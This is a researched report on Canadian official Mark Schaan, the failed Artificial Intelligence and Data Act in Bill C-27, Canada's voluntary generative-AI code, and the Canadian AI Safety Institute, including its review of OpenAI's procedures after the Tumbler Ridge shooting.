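# Mark Schaan and Canada's AI Legislation and AI Safety Institute

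## Mark Schaan's career and the AI bill of 2022

Mark Schaan is a Canadian public servant who became associate deputy minister at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) in October 2025. His public record on artificial intelligence begins with Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. Part 3 of the bill was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the first general law on private-sector AI that a Canadian government put to Parliament. Schaan was the senior official who answered members' questions about it before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee). The bill died in committee in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, and no general AI statute has replaced it. Schaan's testimony is therefore one of the main public records of how the government intended AIDA to work.

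### Career

Schaan studied at the University of Waterloo and then, as a Rhodes Scholar, at Oxford, where he earned a master's degree in comparative social policy (2004) and a doctorate in social policy (2010), according to the biography *Mark Schaan* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). The federal government selected him for its Recruitment of Policy Leaders program, according to a profile by the business school Ivey. He rose to director general of ISED's Marketplace Framework Policy Branch, a post listed on the OECD's speaker page *Mark Schaan*.

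Schaan was senior assistant deputy minister for strategy and innovation policy at ISED during most of the committee's work on Bill C-27. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Innovation department's top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council* that he managed the bill and Canada's part in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body. On July 29, 2024, he moved to the new position of deputy secretary to the cabinet (artificial intelligence) at the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, according to a notice from the Prime Minister of Canada (2024). In an interview for Global Government Forum's *Boosting productivity with AI* (2025), Schaan named his secretariat's existence as its main achievement of the year. He had left ISED before the government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024.

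Mark Carney, who succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister in 2025, assigned Schaan to directly support Evan Solomon, Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The date is slightly unclear because the other moves in the notice from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) took effect on June 20 and 30, while Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada dates the assignment to July. The department dates his confirmation as associate deputy minister to October 2025 and still listed him under that title in June 2026. Whether he held the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

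### What an official does before a committee

A deputy minister is the most senior public servant in a Canadian department, and associate and assistant deputy ministers rank below. None of them is a politician. By convention, the minister answers to Parliament for a policy, while officials explain to committees what a clause requires, how it fits with other statutes, and why the government preferred one design to another. Officials speak for the government of the day, and the advice they give the minister in private may differ from what they later explain in public. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's biography of another associate deputy minister, *Kaili Levesque*, describes her work in an earlier post of the same rank as supporting ministerial decisions with "fearless and informed advice."

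The committee's first meeting on Bill C-27, on September 26, 2023, followed this division of labour. The chair introduced Schaan as "a regular at this committee" who was there to accompany the minister, François-Philippe Champagne (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science and Technology* (2023)). Champagne made the opening statement and announced the changes the government would propose. When members later pressed for the wording of those changes, it was again the minister who replied, in a letter of November 2023 (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023)).

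When Schaan told members why the bill gave a power to the minister, he was stating the government's reason. There is little public evidence of how far he shaped that choice himself, beyond Hemmadi's report that he ran the file.

### The bill and the companies it would have bound

Champagne introduced Bill C-27 on June 16, 2022. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, written for the Library of Parliament (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), describes its four parts. Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, would replace the privacy rules that had governed Canadian business since 2000. Part 2 would create a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties under that act. Part 3 was AIDA, and Part 4 dealt with coming into force. AIDA was new, but most of the privacy material came from Bill C-11, which had died when Parliament was dissolved for an election in August 2021.

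AIDA covered AI systems in international and interprovincial trade and commerce, and it defined them broadly. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows the original definition alongside the later changes. The original covered technology that processes data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, by machine learning "or another technique," to produce content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. A person was "responsible" for a system if they designed it, developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation. Several firms could be responsible for one system at once.

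The act did not apply to federal government institutions. It also exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment (the signals intelligence agency). Cabinet could add other federal or provincial bodies to this list by regulation. On a plain reading, the second exemption would also have covered a private contractor's system if one of these bodies controlled it.

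ISED gave an example of how responsibility would pass along a chain of developers in the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, an explanatory paper with no legal force. In the example, a university researcher publishes a new model. The researcher would have no duties under AIDA, because the activity is not commercial and a model alone is not a complete AI system. Firm A trains the model on its own data, uses it to build a high-impact system and sells that system, so it would have to meet the requirements for development and for making a system available. Firm B buys and runs the system, so it would have to monitor it, publish a description of it and check that its own use stays within the limits Firm A documented. If the system caused harm, Firm B would be liable only for failures in managing its operation. By the same reasoning, the duties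 on "making available" did not apply to open-source models, but they did apply to a fully working high-impact system, even if its maker gave it away.

### The duties

Nearly all the duties depended on whether an AI system was "high-impact." Anyone responsible for an AI system had to assess this first. If the system was high-impact, they had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output from its use. They also had to set up measures to monitor whether people followed the first measures and whether those measures worked.

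The bill defined "harm" as injury to an individual's body or mind, damage to their property, or financial loss to them. It defined "biased output" as output that, directly or indirectly and without justification, treats a person adversely on a ground of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act. The Government of Canada used lending to illustrate what counts as justification. A system could consider income, even though it correlates with race and gender, because income is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. Amplifying that correlation, or using a proxy for race as a sign of creditworthiness, would not be justified.

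The bill required anyone who made a high-impact system available or managed its operation to publish a plain-language description of it on a website, covering its use, the content or decisions it produced and the mitigation measures in place. Those responsible for a system had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if its use caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm." They also had to keep records of their measures and of their reasons for judging a system high-impact or not. Firms that used anonymized data in AI work had to establish measures for anonymizing and managing that data, whether or not the system was high-impact.

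### What the bill left to regulation

AIDA left the criteria for a high-impact system to cabinet, which would set them later by regulation. Until it did, no system would have counted as high-impact, and the duties to mitigate, monitor, publish and notify would have applied to nobody. Regulations were also to settle the meaning of "material harm," the content of records, the qualifications of auditors and the entire scheme of administrative penalties. Sookman (2023), a lawyer who went through the duties one by one, concluded that all the obligations on AI systems were left to future regulations. That is a fair description of the duties' content, though the bill did fix the kinds of duty and who would owe them.

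A statute built this way is called framework legislation. Parliament sets general duties and powers, and the government later fills in the detail through regulations, on which Parliament does not vote. Champagne told the committee that "we deliberately designed a flexible bill" because AI was changing so quickly, and he credited the same flexibility with keeping Canada's existing privacy law usable for two decades. The Government of Canada added that regulations could identify the relevant systems more precisely, be updated, and be matched to foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. But this made the bill hard to judge before the regulations were written, because neither members of Parliament nor the companies selling hiring tools or chatbots could tell from the text whether those products would be covered.

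ISED released the companion document on March 13, 2023, nine months after the bill, to give "better clarity" on it, as Thompson (2023), in *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*, put it. The document listed factors that the government would weigh in defining high impact:

- evidence of risk to health, safety or human rights
- the severity of the possible harm
- the scale of use
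- harm that had already occurred
- whether people could realistically opt out
- imbalances in economic or social circumstances, and the age of the people affected
- how far another law already covered the risk

It also listed four kinds of system "of interest": those that screen people for jobs or services such as credit; biometric systems that identify people or infer things about them; systems that influence behaviour on a large scale, such as online recommendation engines; and systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving software. These were statements of intention, and a later cabinet could have chosen differently.

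The department expected to spend six months consulting on the regulations, twelve months drafting them and three months consulting on the drafts, with three more months before the first set took effect. AIDA would therefore have applied two years after the bill's final passage, and no earlier than 2025 even if Parliament had moved quickly. Champagne later offered to write classes of high-impact systems into the bill itself, partly to address this uncertainty.

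### The minister and the Commissioner

The minister of innovation would have administered the act. If the minister had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, he or she could order a company to carry out an audit or hire an independent auditor, at the company's own expense, and could then order it to fix what the audit found. The minister could also demand records and require a company to publish information about its compliance, except confidential business information. The minister's strongest power was to order those responsible for a high-impact system to stop using or offering it if it posed "a serious risk of imminent harm." Any of these orders would have had the force of a court order once filed in the Federal Court.

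AIDA also provided for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, who would have had less independence than the title suggests. Under section 33, the minister "may" designate a senior official as Commissioner and delegate powers to that person, except the power to make regulations. The Commissioner would have been a public servant working under the minister, who could also have chosen to appoint nobody. In the privacy half of the same bill, by contrast, the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, would have investigated and issued orders, and a separate tribunal, which had no role under AIDA, would have decided on penalties.

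The Government of Canada defended the arrangement by arguing that AI regulation was new, that enforcement decisions would shape policy, and that enforcement and policy therefore had to develop together under the minister in the early years. It also argued that a Commissioner with a statutory title would still be separate enough from the rest of ISED to build up expertise. But the same department also promotes the AI industry. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) later made the bill's close tie to economic development central to its criticism.

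### Penalties

AIDA had three tracks of enforcement. Administrative penalties were for ordinary violations, and the bill gave no amounts for them. Regulatory offences covered breaches of the duties described above, as well as obstructing the minister or supplying false information; a company could defend itself by proving due diligence. The third track consisted of three general offences that applied to any AI system, high-impact or not:

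- possessing or using personal information for AI work while knowing or believing that someone had obtained it illegally
- making a system available while knowing, or being reckless as to whether, it was likely to cause serious harm, where it then did so
- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, where that loss followed

The minister could refer a case to the Public Prosecution Service but had no say in whether it went to court.

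The privacy act in Part 1 had its own penalties, and the ceilings happen to match.

| Penalty | Who would impose it | Maximum for an organization | Prison for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, administrative penalty | Left to regulation | Left to regulation | No |
| AIDA, regulatory offence | Criminal court | $10 million or 3% of global revenue | No |
| AIDA, general offence | Criminal court | $25 million or 5% of global revenue | Up to five years less a day |
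| Privacy act, administrative penalty | Tribunal | $10 million or 3% of global revenue | No |
| Privacy act, offence | Criminal court | $25 million or 5% of global revenue | No |

In each case the higher of the two figures applied. Amounts are in Canadian dollars, and the court maximums are for prosecution on indictment, the more serious form. The same $10 million or 3% was a tribunal's penalty under the privacy act and a fine after a criminal conviction under AIDA. Even the bill's sponsor could easily confuse the two regimes. When asked about companies' misuse of personal data under the privacy act, Champagne told the committee that the sanctions "could go up to imprisonment." According to the summary by Charland and colleagues, the privacy act's offences carry only fines, and only AIDA's general offences can lead to prison.

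## Defending and amending the bill in committee, 2023 to 2025

Champagne opened the industry committee's study of Bill C-27 on September 26, 2023, by announcing eight amendments to his bill, three on privacy and five on AIDA. He promised to define classes of high-impact system, create separate duties for general-purpose AI systems (those designed for many tasks, such as ChatGPT), and distinguish firms that develop AI from firms that use it. He also promised a stronger AI and Data Commissioner and closer alignment with the EU AI Act and with other advanced economies in the OECD. He presented the amendments as proof that he had listened, but members wanted to see the wording.

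### The dispute over the missing text

Brian Masse, a New Democrat, interrupted Champagne to ask whether the amendments had been drafted or were only ideas. Later in the meeting, according to openparliament.ca's transcript, Champagne appeared to say that he already had a draft. On September 28, the committee ordered him to produce the amendments. He replied on October 3, describing the proposals in general terms and saying that his officials were still drafting them with the Department of Justice.

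Schaan and three colleagues therefore had no legal text to explain when they returned on October 17. Rick Perkins, the Conservative industry critic, asked which words would change in the privacy act's purpose clause. Schaan could say only where "fundamental" would probably go. Perkins then moved to summon the deputy minister, obtain Champagne's speaking notes and suspend the study until the documents arrived, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 089* (2023).

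The complaint was also practical, because dozens of witnesses were preparing to comment on clauses the minister had said he would replace, and some were paying lawyers to do it. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, answered that the minister's letter was more detailed than the "legalese" of actual amendments would be. That was a poor answer, because a lawyer cannot tell from a statement of intent which companies a clause will cover.

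After more than an hour of argument, the committee voted 11 to 0 for Masse's compromise. The government would hand over the three privacy amendments by October 20, and the AIDA text could wait until the hearings turned to AI. That left roughly half an hour for questioning officials. Champagne sent the AIDA amendments on November 28, more than 17 months after introducing the bill.

### The text of November 2023

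The largest change was a schedule listing seven classes of use. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be said to fall within one of them:

- decisions about employment, from recruitment to termination
- decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and with what priority
- biometric identification (except to authenticate people with their consent) and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
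- moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices that the Food and Drugs Act already covers
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them
- helping police and other peace officers carry out their duties

Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation, but would first have to consider the severity and extent of the impacts, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. The classes included entries for courts and police, although the bill exempted federal institutions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada explained in a guide it attached to the amendments that the duties would fall on the private firms that sell or run such systems.

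General-purpose systems got their own list of duties. Before releasing one, a company would have to assess the effects of any reasonably foreseeable use, reduce the risks, test whether its measures worked and build in features for human oversight. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would have to make "best efforts" to let the public detect that output, either unaided or with free software. The department chose this softer standard because watermarking was still unreliable. A qualified third party would also have to check the company's compliance, which the list for high-impact systems did not require. The operator of any AI system that people could mistake for a human would have to tell them promptly that it was AI.

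The amendments also dropped the single category of "person responsible" and assigned duties by role. The original text left the division of responsibility unclear, and developers had complained that it might hold them accountable for what customers did after a sale. Perkins told the committee that an academic could go to jail for a system that a company commercialized years later. He overstated the danger, since prison terms applied only to the three general offences, which required knowledge, belief, intent or recklessness.

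To align the act with foreign rules, the government rewrote the definition of an AI system around "inference," as the new OECD definition does. It also specified that duties would begin only when a company put a system or model on the market or into use, which excluded research and development. Any firm that made or ran a high-impact or general-purpose system would need a written accountability framework scaled to its size and the risk.

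### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose one company trains a model, a second builds it into software that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses the software to choose whom to interview.

| | Bill as tabled | Bill with the 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software high-impact? | Only if later regulations covered it | Yes, under the employment class |
| Model developer | Probably no duties, since ISED did not regard a model alone as a complete AI system | Take measures on training data and biased output; supply a model card describing the model |
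| Software vendor | Assess and reduce risks, monitor the measures, publish a description | Assess foreseeable uses, reduce risks, test the measures, enable human oversight, ensure reliability, supply a manual |
| Employer | Much the same duties, for its own operation of the system | Oversee the system, collect users' feedback, publish a description, stop and report after serious harm |

The amended version is much clearer. If the software marked down applicants with gaps in their careers, and so disadvantaged women without justification, the vendor and the employer would both have had to look for that bias and reduce it. If the employer had reasonable grounds to believe that the vendor had skipped a required step, it would also have had to make sure that someone completed it.

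However, an operator had to suspend a system and report to the Commissioner only when it found "serious harm," or found that its safeguards against such harm did not work. The guide's examples of serious harm were death and bodily injury, so a biased ranking might never have triggered a report. The amended AIDA did not require the employer to tell each applicant that software had ranked them. Champagne had told the committee that people needed to know when AI had decided on a loan or an insurance policy, but the bill required only a general description on a public website.

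A loan-screening system would probably have fallen under the second class, though the schedule did not mention loans. Champagne had given loans as an example of a high-impact decision, and the guide cited redlining, the practice of denying people services because of their neighbourhood.

### Schaan's case for a general law

Champagne gave the fullest defence of framework legislation. On September 26, he argued that a prescriptive law might be obsolete within five years, while Parliament gets a chance to update such laws perhaps once a decade, according to openparliament.ca. His model was again the existing privacy statute, yet he had opened the same meeting by urging members to replace it because it predated Facebook and the iPhone. His example shows that a law of broad principles can last a long time, but not that it keeps up with technology.

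On October 17, Schaan made a narrower case about how AIDA would fit with other laws. Lemire asked whether creators could count on fair compensation when AI systems used their work. Schaan replied that the Copyright Act was the most effective way to deal with that, and that the government had launched a separate consultation on it. He called AIDA "a law of general application" for AI systems with significant effects on society or the economy. On this view, AIDA did not need to settle every dispute about AI because specialized statutes would still apply.

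He also defended the design on international grounds. He told Masse that AI models and data cross borders, so countries need common principles, but that each will apply them through its own legal system: the EU through its AI Act, Canada through AIDA, and the United States through company commitments and an expected executive order. Canada could keep adjusting its regulations as international talks continued. In an earlier answer to Masse, he had conceded the drawback of this approach. Generative AI could already cause harm, but the regulations had yet to take shape, and the government was relying on a voluntary code in the meantime.

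Schaan applied similar reasoning in April 2024, when the Conservatives proposed a preamble to the privacy act that mentioned AI systems. He warned that naming one technology in a "principles-based and technology-neutral statute" could make the act harder to interpret.

Schaan gave few public answers on AIDA, partly because the committee had decided to study privacy first. When Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal, asked about penalties under both acts, Schaan said he would begin with privacy and then turn to AIDA, but time ran out before he reached it.

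### The critics and the replies

Champagne said that his office and department had held more than 300 meetings on the bill. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, objected that this was a small number for a country of 40 million, and that the meetings had mostly concerned privacy. Champagne replied that the government knew Canada's AI companies well and had consulted experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Schaan later told the committee that several rounds of public consultation had led first to Bill C-11 and then to Bill C-27.

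That history supports Généreux's point more than it rebuts it. The earlier consultations that Schaan listed were about innovation, data and privacy, and the 300 discussions took place after the government tabled the bill. When a Liberal member asked Schaan what the government had learned from those discussions, all his examples concerned privacy. Civil-society groups and First Nations also complained about the consultation. Schaan did not discuss First Nations in his answers that day, and the November guide refers to "stakeholders" throughout without mentioning First Nations.

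The amendments only partly met the complaint that AIDA left too much to regulation. Parliament would have decided which uses were high-impact at the start, which made the bill's scope much more certain. But seven of the eight duties in the new section on releasing a high-impact system depended on regulations, directly or through the section on models, and the eighth was to test the safeguards that the regulations would describe. The department argued that a hospital system and a policing system need different rules, and that the rules must change with the technology. That is a good reason to put technical standards in regulations, but a weaker one for leaving the basic content of nearly every duty to them.

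The guide acknowledged concerns that the minister would both enforce the law and promote the industry. The amendments gave the Commissioner the power to order audits, enter business premises and test AI systems. The minister could request an audit, but the Commissioner would have to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. This would have protected investigations from some political pressure. But the Commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and only the minister could order a company to fix a violation or shut a system down. If the minister appointed no Commissioner, the minister would also exercise the Commissioner's powers.

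Critics also called the definition of harm too narrow because it covered injury to individuals but not damage to communities or society. The government responded by requiring cabinet to consider effects on society and human rights when it changed the schedule, and it included online platforms because of their cumulative influence. But it did not change the definition. A company would have had to assess the "adverse impacts" of its system, a broad phrase, but reduce only the risks of "harm or biased output." It could have identified a danger to public debate without having a duty to act on it. No member asked Schaan about this on October 17.

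Perkins attacked the schedule from the opposite direction, arguing in April 2024 that the entry on online platforms would let the government decide what Canadians saw on social media. He asked whether any country besides China had such a law. Schaan answered briefly, between points of order, that the schedule listed types of system that would be regulated, and that international bodies were paying close attention to recommendation systems. He did not say whether another country had a similar provision. Perkins raised the subject again with the deputy minister, Simon Kennedy, and spoke of a "power to censor the Internet," according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence of meeting #123 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

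The amendments imposed duties of risk assessment, testing and oversight, and did not allow the minister to order a platform to remove a particular post. But they also required "all measures prescribed by regulation" and set few limits on what those measures could be. Perkins exaggerated the power, but the government could have answered the criticism better with a tighter clause.

Businesses worried about cost, overlapping rules and differences from foreign law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, urged caution in its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024), noting that Canada was strong in AI development but slow in adoption. The government had already offered businesses several concessions, such as excluding medical devices and requiring the Commissioner to consider a firm's size. Other witnesses, including Bengio and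 Alexandre Shee, an industry expert, wanted Parliament to fix the bill's flaws and pass it. Champagne made the same case in his covering letter, arguing that further delay would leave AI systems unregulated for many more years.

### Clause-by-clause study

The committee set aside April and May 2024 to go through the bill line by line and vote on amendments. Schaan attended as an adviser. When asked whether the government would object to a Conservative proposal, he said he could speak only for the department.

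The first session, on April 8, began with a Conservative motion to hold four meetings on Canada's weak productivity. Liberal and Bloc members called it a delaying tactic, and the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology defeated it 7 to 4, according to its *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Members then spent at least 45 minutes debating whether to change "the schedule" to "Schedule 1" in the privacy part of the bill. Schaan explained repeatedly that the change followed a drafting convention recommended by the Department of Justice. Perkins insisted that the change was connected to the AIDA schedule, which the government wanted to call Schedule 2, and used this to raise online content.

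The change passed 6 to 5. It was the first of 156 amendments to clause 2 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2024). Clause 2 contained the entire new privacy act, while AIDA was in clause 39. Six meetings later, the committee was still on clause 2, debating the seventh Conservative amendment. By June 17 it was working on a competition bill, according to the committee's *Evidence Number 131* (2024). Schaan left for the Privy Council Office in July. The committee had not reached AIDA when prorogation, the formal end of the parliamentary session, killed Bill C-27 in January 2025.

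### Why the bill failed

Prorogation was the immediate cause of the bill's failure, but the government had already had two and a half years to pass it. Ten months passed between the bill's introduction and its referral to committee, and five more before the committee began its study. Opposition parties had no part in either delay. The government then announced major changes without releasing the text.

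Conservative tactics slowed the clause-by-clause study, as the debate over a single numeral shows, but they don't explain everything. In October 2023 the New Democrats and the Bloc also considered the demand for legal text legitimate, and the Liberals eventually voted for it too. The Liberals could not win a committee vote alone, but the April 8 result shows they could find the support they needed.

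Putting three acts in one bill probably did the most damage to AIDA. Masse had wanted the acts separated from the start, and he told Schaan in April that keeping them together was a political choice. Schaan replied that this was a separate question from the amendment under discussion, and that the three acts would become separate statutes once passed. But while they remained one bill, AIDA had to wait behind a privacy act with more than 150 proposed amendments. The committee could have voted on a separate AI bill, though that bill would have faced the same critics and might have been defeated.

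Ana Brandusescu, who appeared before the committee in December 2023, and Renee Sieber later argued that the problem was AIDA's substance, above all its close tie to economic development. Their criticism helps explain why the bill had so few committed defenders outside government. It is harder to show that the criticism stopped the bill, because the committee never voted on AIDA.

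## The voluntary code, international cooperation and the AI Safety Institute

While AIDA was still in committee, the government took two steps on AI that did not depend on the bill. In September 2023 it published a code of conduct that companies could sign, and in November 2024 it launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a research body inside ISED. Both remained in place after the bill died, but neither can force companies to act.

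### The voluntary code

On September 27, 2023, the day after he opened the committee's study of Bill C-27, Champagne announced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems. The code groups its measures under accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. Signatories agree to assess the harm their systems could foreseeably cause, including through malicious use. Developers also agree to check training data for bias and to test their systems by trying to make them fail. Developers of systems available to the public make extra commitments, such as outside audits before release and a free method of detecting the system's output. The code has no enforcement mechanism and no penalties for companies that break it.

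Schaan explained the code's origin to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology three weeks later, when Brian Masse asked who was and wasn't involved. In spring 2023 the G7's digital ministers met in Gunma, Japan, and recommended that their leaders take up generative AI. The leaders agreed at their Hiroshima summit and asked the ministers to work on principles and possibly a code of conduct. Schaan said Canada had been "very active" in developing the ministers' recommendation. The Biden administration then obtained commitments from the largest American developers. Canada wanted something of its own to bring to the G7 talks and needed a stopgap at home until AIDA's regulations were ready. The department held round tables with companies that were deploying the technology, consulted some academics and civil-society groups, and wrote the code.

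He named five Canadian companies among the signatories: Cohere, Coveo, OpenText, BlackBerry and "Aida", which is almost certainly Ada, a Toronto company that makes customer-service chatbots. The Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, had endorsed the code. OpenAI and Google, whose models Canadians were far more likely to be using, had made their promises to the White House.

Masse asked twice whether any part of the industry was missing. Schaan replied that the companies that would implement the code had been "principally involved in its structure" and that the department remained open to discussion, but he did not name anyone who had refused. Involving the signatories probably made the code easier for them to sign, but it also gave them a chance to keep out expensive requirements.

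The best-known refusal came from Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify. He wrote on X that Canada needed builders more than referees and should leave regulation to other countries. That was a strong reaction to a document with no penalties, but Schaan's testimony gave Lütke some support for connecting the code with regulation. Schaan told Masse that companies that signed would be well prepared when regulation arrived.

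### A bridge to regulation

Masse also asked how much of the code would end up in AIDA's regulations. Schaan answered that "the code is not regulation and the code will not be regulation," and called it a bridge until regulation was in place. He added that writing a code that conflicted with the government's eventual rules would have been silly, and that the code's headings matched those in AIDA's companion document.

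The government would write the regulations separately, but a company that followed the code would already be doing much of what the regulations required. The plan made sense as long as regulations were coming. Even on ISED's schedule, the code would have been needed until at least 2025.

AIDA died in January 2025. Schaan was right that the code would not become regulation, but it could no longer serve as an interim measure until the bill took effect. Some companies had signed it to prepare for a law that never came, and the legal position of those that had refused did not change. The government kept the code, and in March 2025 it published a guide to applying it and announced more signatories.

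A voluntary code can be useful without a law behind it, because customers and journalists can hold companies to it. This works only if outsiders can see whether a company is keeping its promises, and Canada's code set up no public system for checking.

### From Hiroshima to San Francisco

The G7 published principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on October 30, 2023, about a month after Canada's code. Schaan had told Masse to expect an international code from the G7 talks.

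Champagne then travelled to England for the summit at Bletchley Park, the first intergovernmental meeting on AI safety. In the declaration they signed there, Canada and the other participants warned that people could misuse the most advanced systems for disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024). Britain and the United States announced safety institutes at the summit, and Champagne said in an interview there that he was interested in a Canadian one. The OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) describes CAISI as a direct response to Canada's commitments at Bletchley.

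In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, Canada and ten other governments agreed that their institutes would work together. Canada thus became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes six months before it had an institute. In May it also announced a partnership with Britain on the science of AI safety. The network first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024, eight days after CAISI's launch. CAISI co-led the discussions on synthetic content (text, images, audio and video made by AI), so officials must have done much of the preparation before the Institute formally existed.

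*Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that leading AI developers had urged the institutes to collaborate so that developers would not have to submit their models to each one separately. Collaboration also suited Canada, whose small institute could learn from tests that Britain or the United States had the staff and access to run. CAISI later signed a memorandum with Australia, and in July 2025 it joined the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

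Schaan's documented part in this diplomacy is limited. He told Masse about Canada's G7 work on the department's behalf, and he managed Canada's role in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. He is not known to have had a role in the Bletchley, Seoul or San Francisco meetings.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The federal budget of April 2024 set aside $50 million over five years for the Institute, about 2% of a $2.4 billion package for AI. Champagne launched it in Montréal on November 12, 2024. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a dedicated office at ISED oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. Two programmes outside that office carry out most of the research.

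The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs much of the national AI strategy, received $27 million to fund projects that researchers propose. According to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), a council of researchers and representatives of the partner institutes would guide the programme, initially using an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio to guide its priorities. Some of the money would also help the three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Toronto and Montréal, hire scientists to work on safety.

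The National Research Council, the government's own research organization, carries out projects the government chooses, such as work on cybersecurity or joint work with foreign institutes. After CIFAR's share, $23 million remained for the Council's projects and the ISED office together, or less than $5 million a year.

CAISI has no statutory basis and none of the regulatory powers that AIDA would have given the Commissioner and the minister, such as ordering an audit or shutting a system down. It can publish advice and brief ministers, but it can study a model only if the company agrees, which gives companies some influence over what it tests. Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of global government affairs, told Hemmadi that start-ups would be more likely to take part if the evaluations covered what their customers cared about, such as privacy, security and bias.

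### Schaan and the Institute

Schaan was still at ISED when the April budget funded the Institute, so he may well have worked on the proposal. By the time Champagne announced the Institute, Schaan had moved to the Privy Council Office, where his secretariat could also have helped coordinate the launch. There is no public evidence of either. The government's announcement quotes Champagne, Bengio and the heads of CIFAR and the National Research Council, and does not mention Schaan. Departments rarely publish the advice behind a budget measure, so his absence from the public record is only weak evidence that he was not involved.

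Schaan's documented connection with CAISI begins after he returned to ISED. In February 2026 he told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that the Institute focused on deepfakes, cyber capabilities, malicious uses and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) (*Evidence*, 2026). When the chair asked how government could encourage more precaution, he began with "evaluation science," meaning better ways of measuring in advance whether a system could, for example, help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. He spoke as a senior official of the department that houses the Institute, and his testimony does not show that he designed or directed it.

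### What the Institute has produced

CAISI's public output is small. In July 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* listed one blog post under findings and best practices, published on July 8, almost 20 months after CAISI's launch. The post covered what evaluators should report about their tests so that others can understand and use the results. The page also linked to the international network's research agenda on synthetic content. According to the page, CAISI conducts joint testing with its foreign counterparts.

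CIFAR has done more in public. In early 2026 it committed $1 million to a global AI safety initiative and awarded more than $1 million for research on "sociotechnical" problems, which arise from how people and institutions use a technology. University researchers usually publish under their own names, so the Institute has funded more work than its website shows. Some government projects may also be secret. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, expected the National Research Council's programme to include classified work.

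Still, the OECD lists the technical evaluation of advanced models first among CAISI's activities. In July 2026, the Institute's page contained no findings about any particular model.

### The OpenAI review

CAISI's most prominent assignment followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people there, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 over disturbing conversations, but it did not tell the police about the conversations until after the attack.

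Evan Solomon, the AI minister, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and found its procedures inadequate, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Schaan told senators that week that the government had pressed the company to contact police when there was a credible threat. OpenAI then wrote to Solomon that under its new rules it would have referred the shooter's account to the police. It disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and promised to improve that system.

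Solomon met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in March. He asked the company to revisit messages it had flagged during the previous year and asked CAISI's experts to assess the new procedures, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. OpenAI also promised a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. Solomon said he told the company it must "protect our children or the hammer comes down," according to iNFOnews.

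On April 10 he announced that CAISI had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). "We will get accountability," he said. CAISI's page listed no such report in July, and it is unconfirmed whether the Institute has completed one. The government had asked CAISI to give technical advice to the minister's office, so a finished report might never become public.

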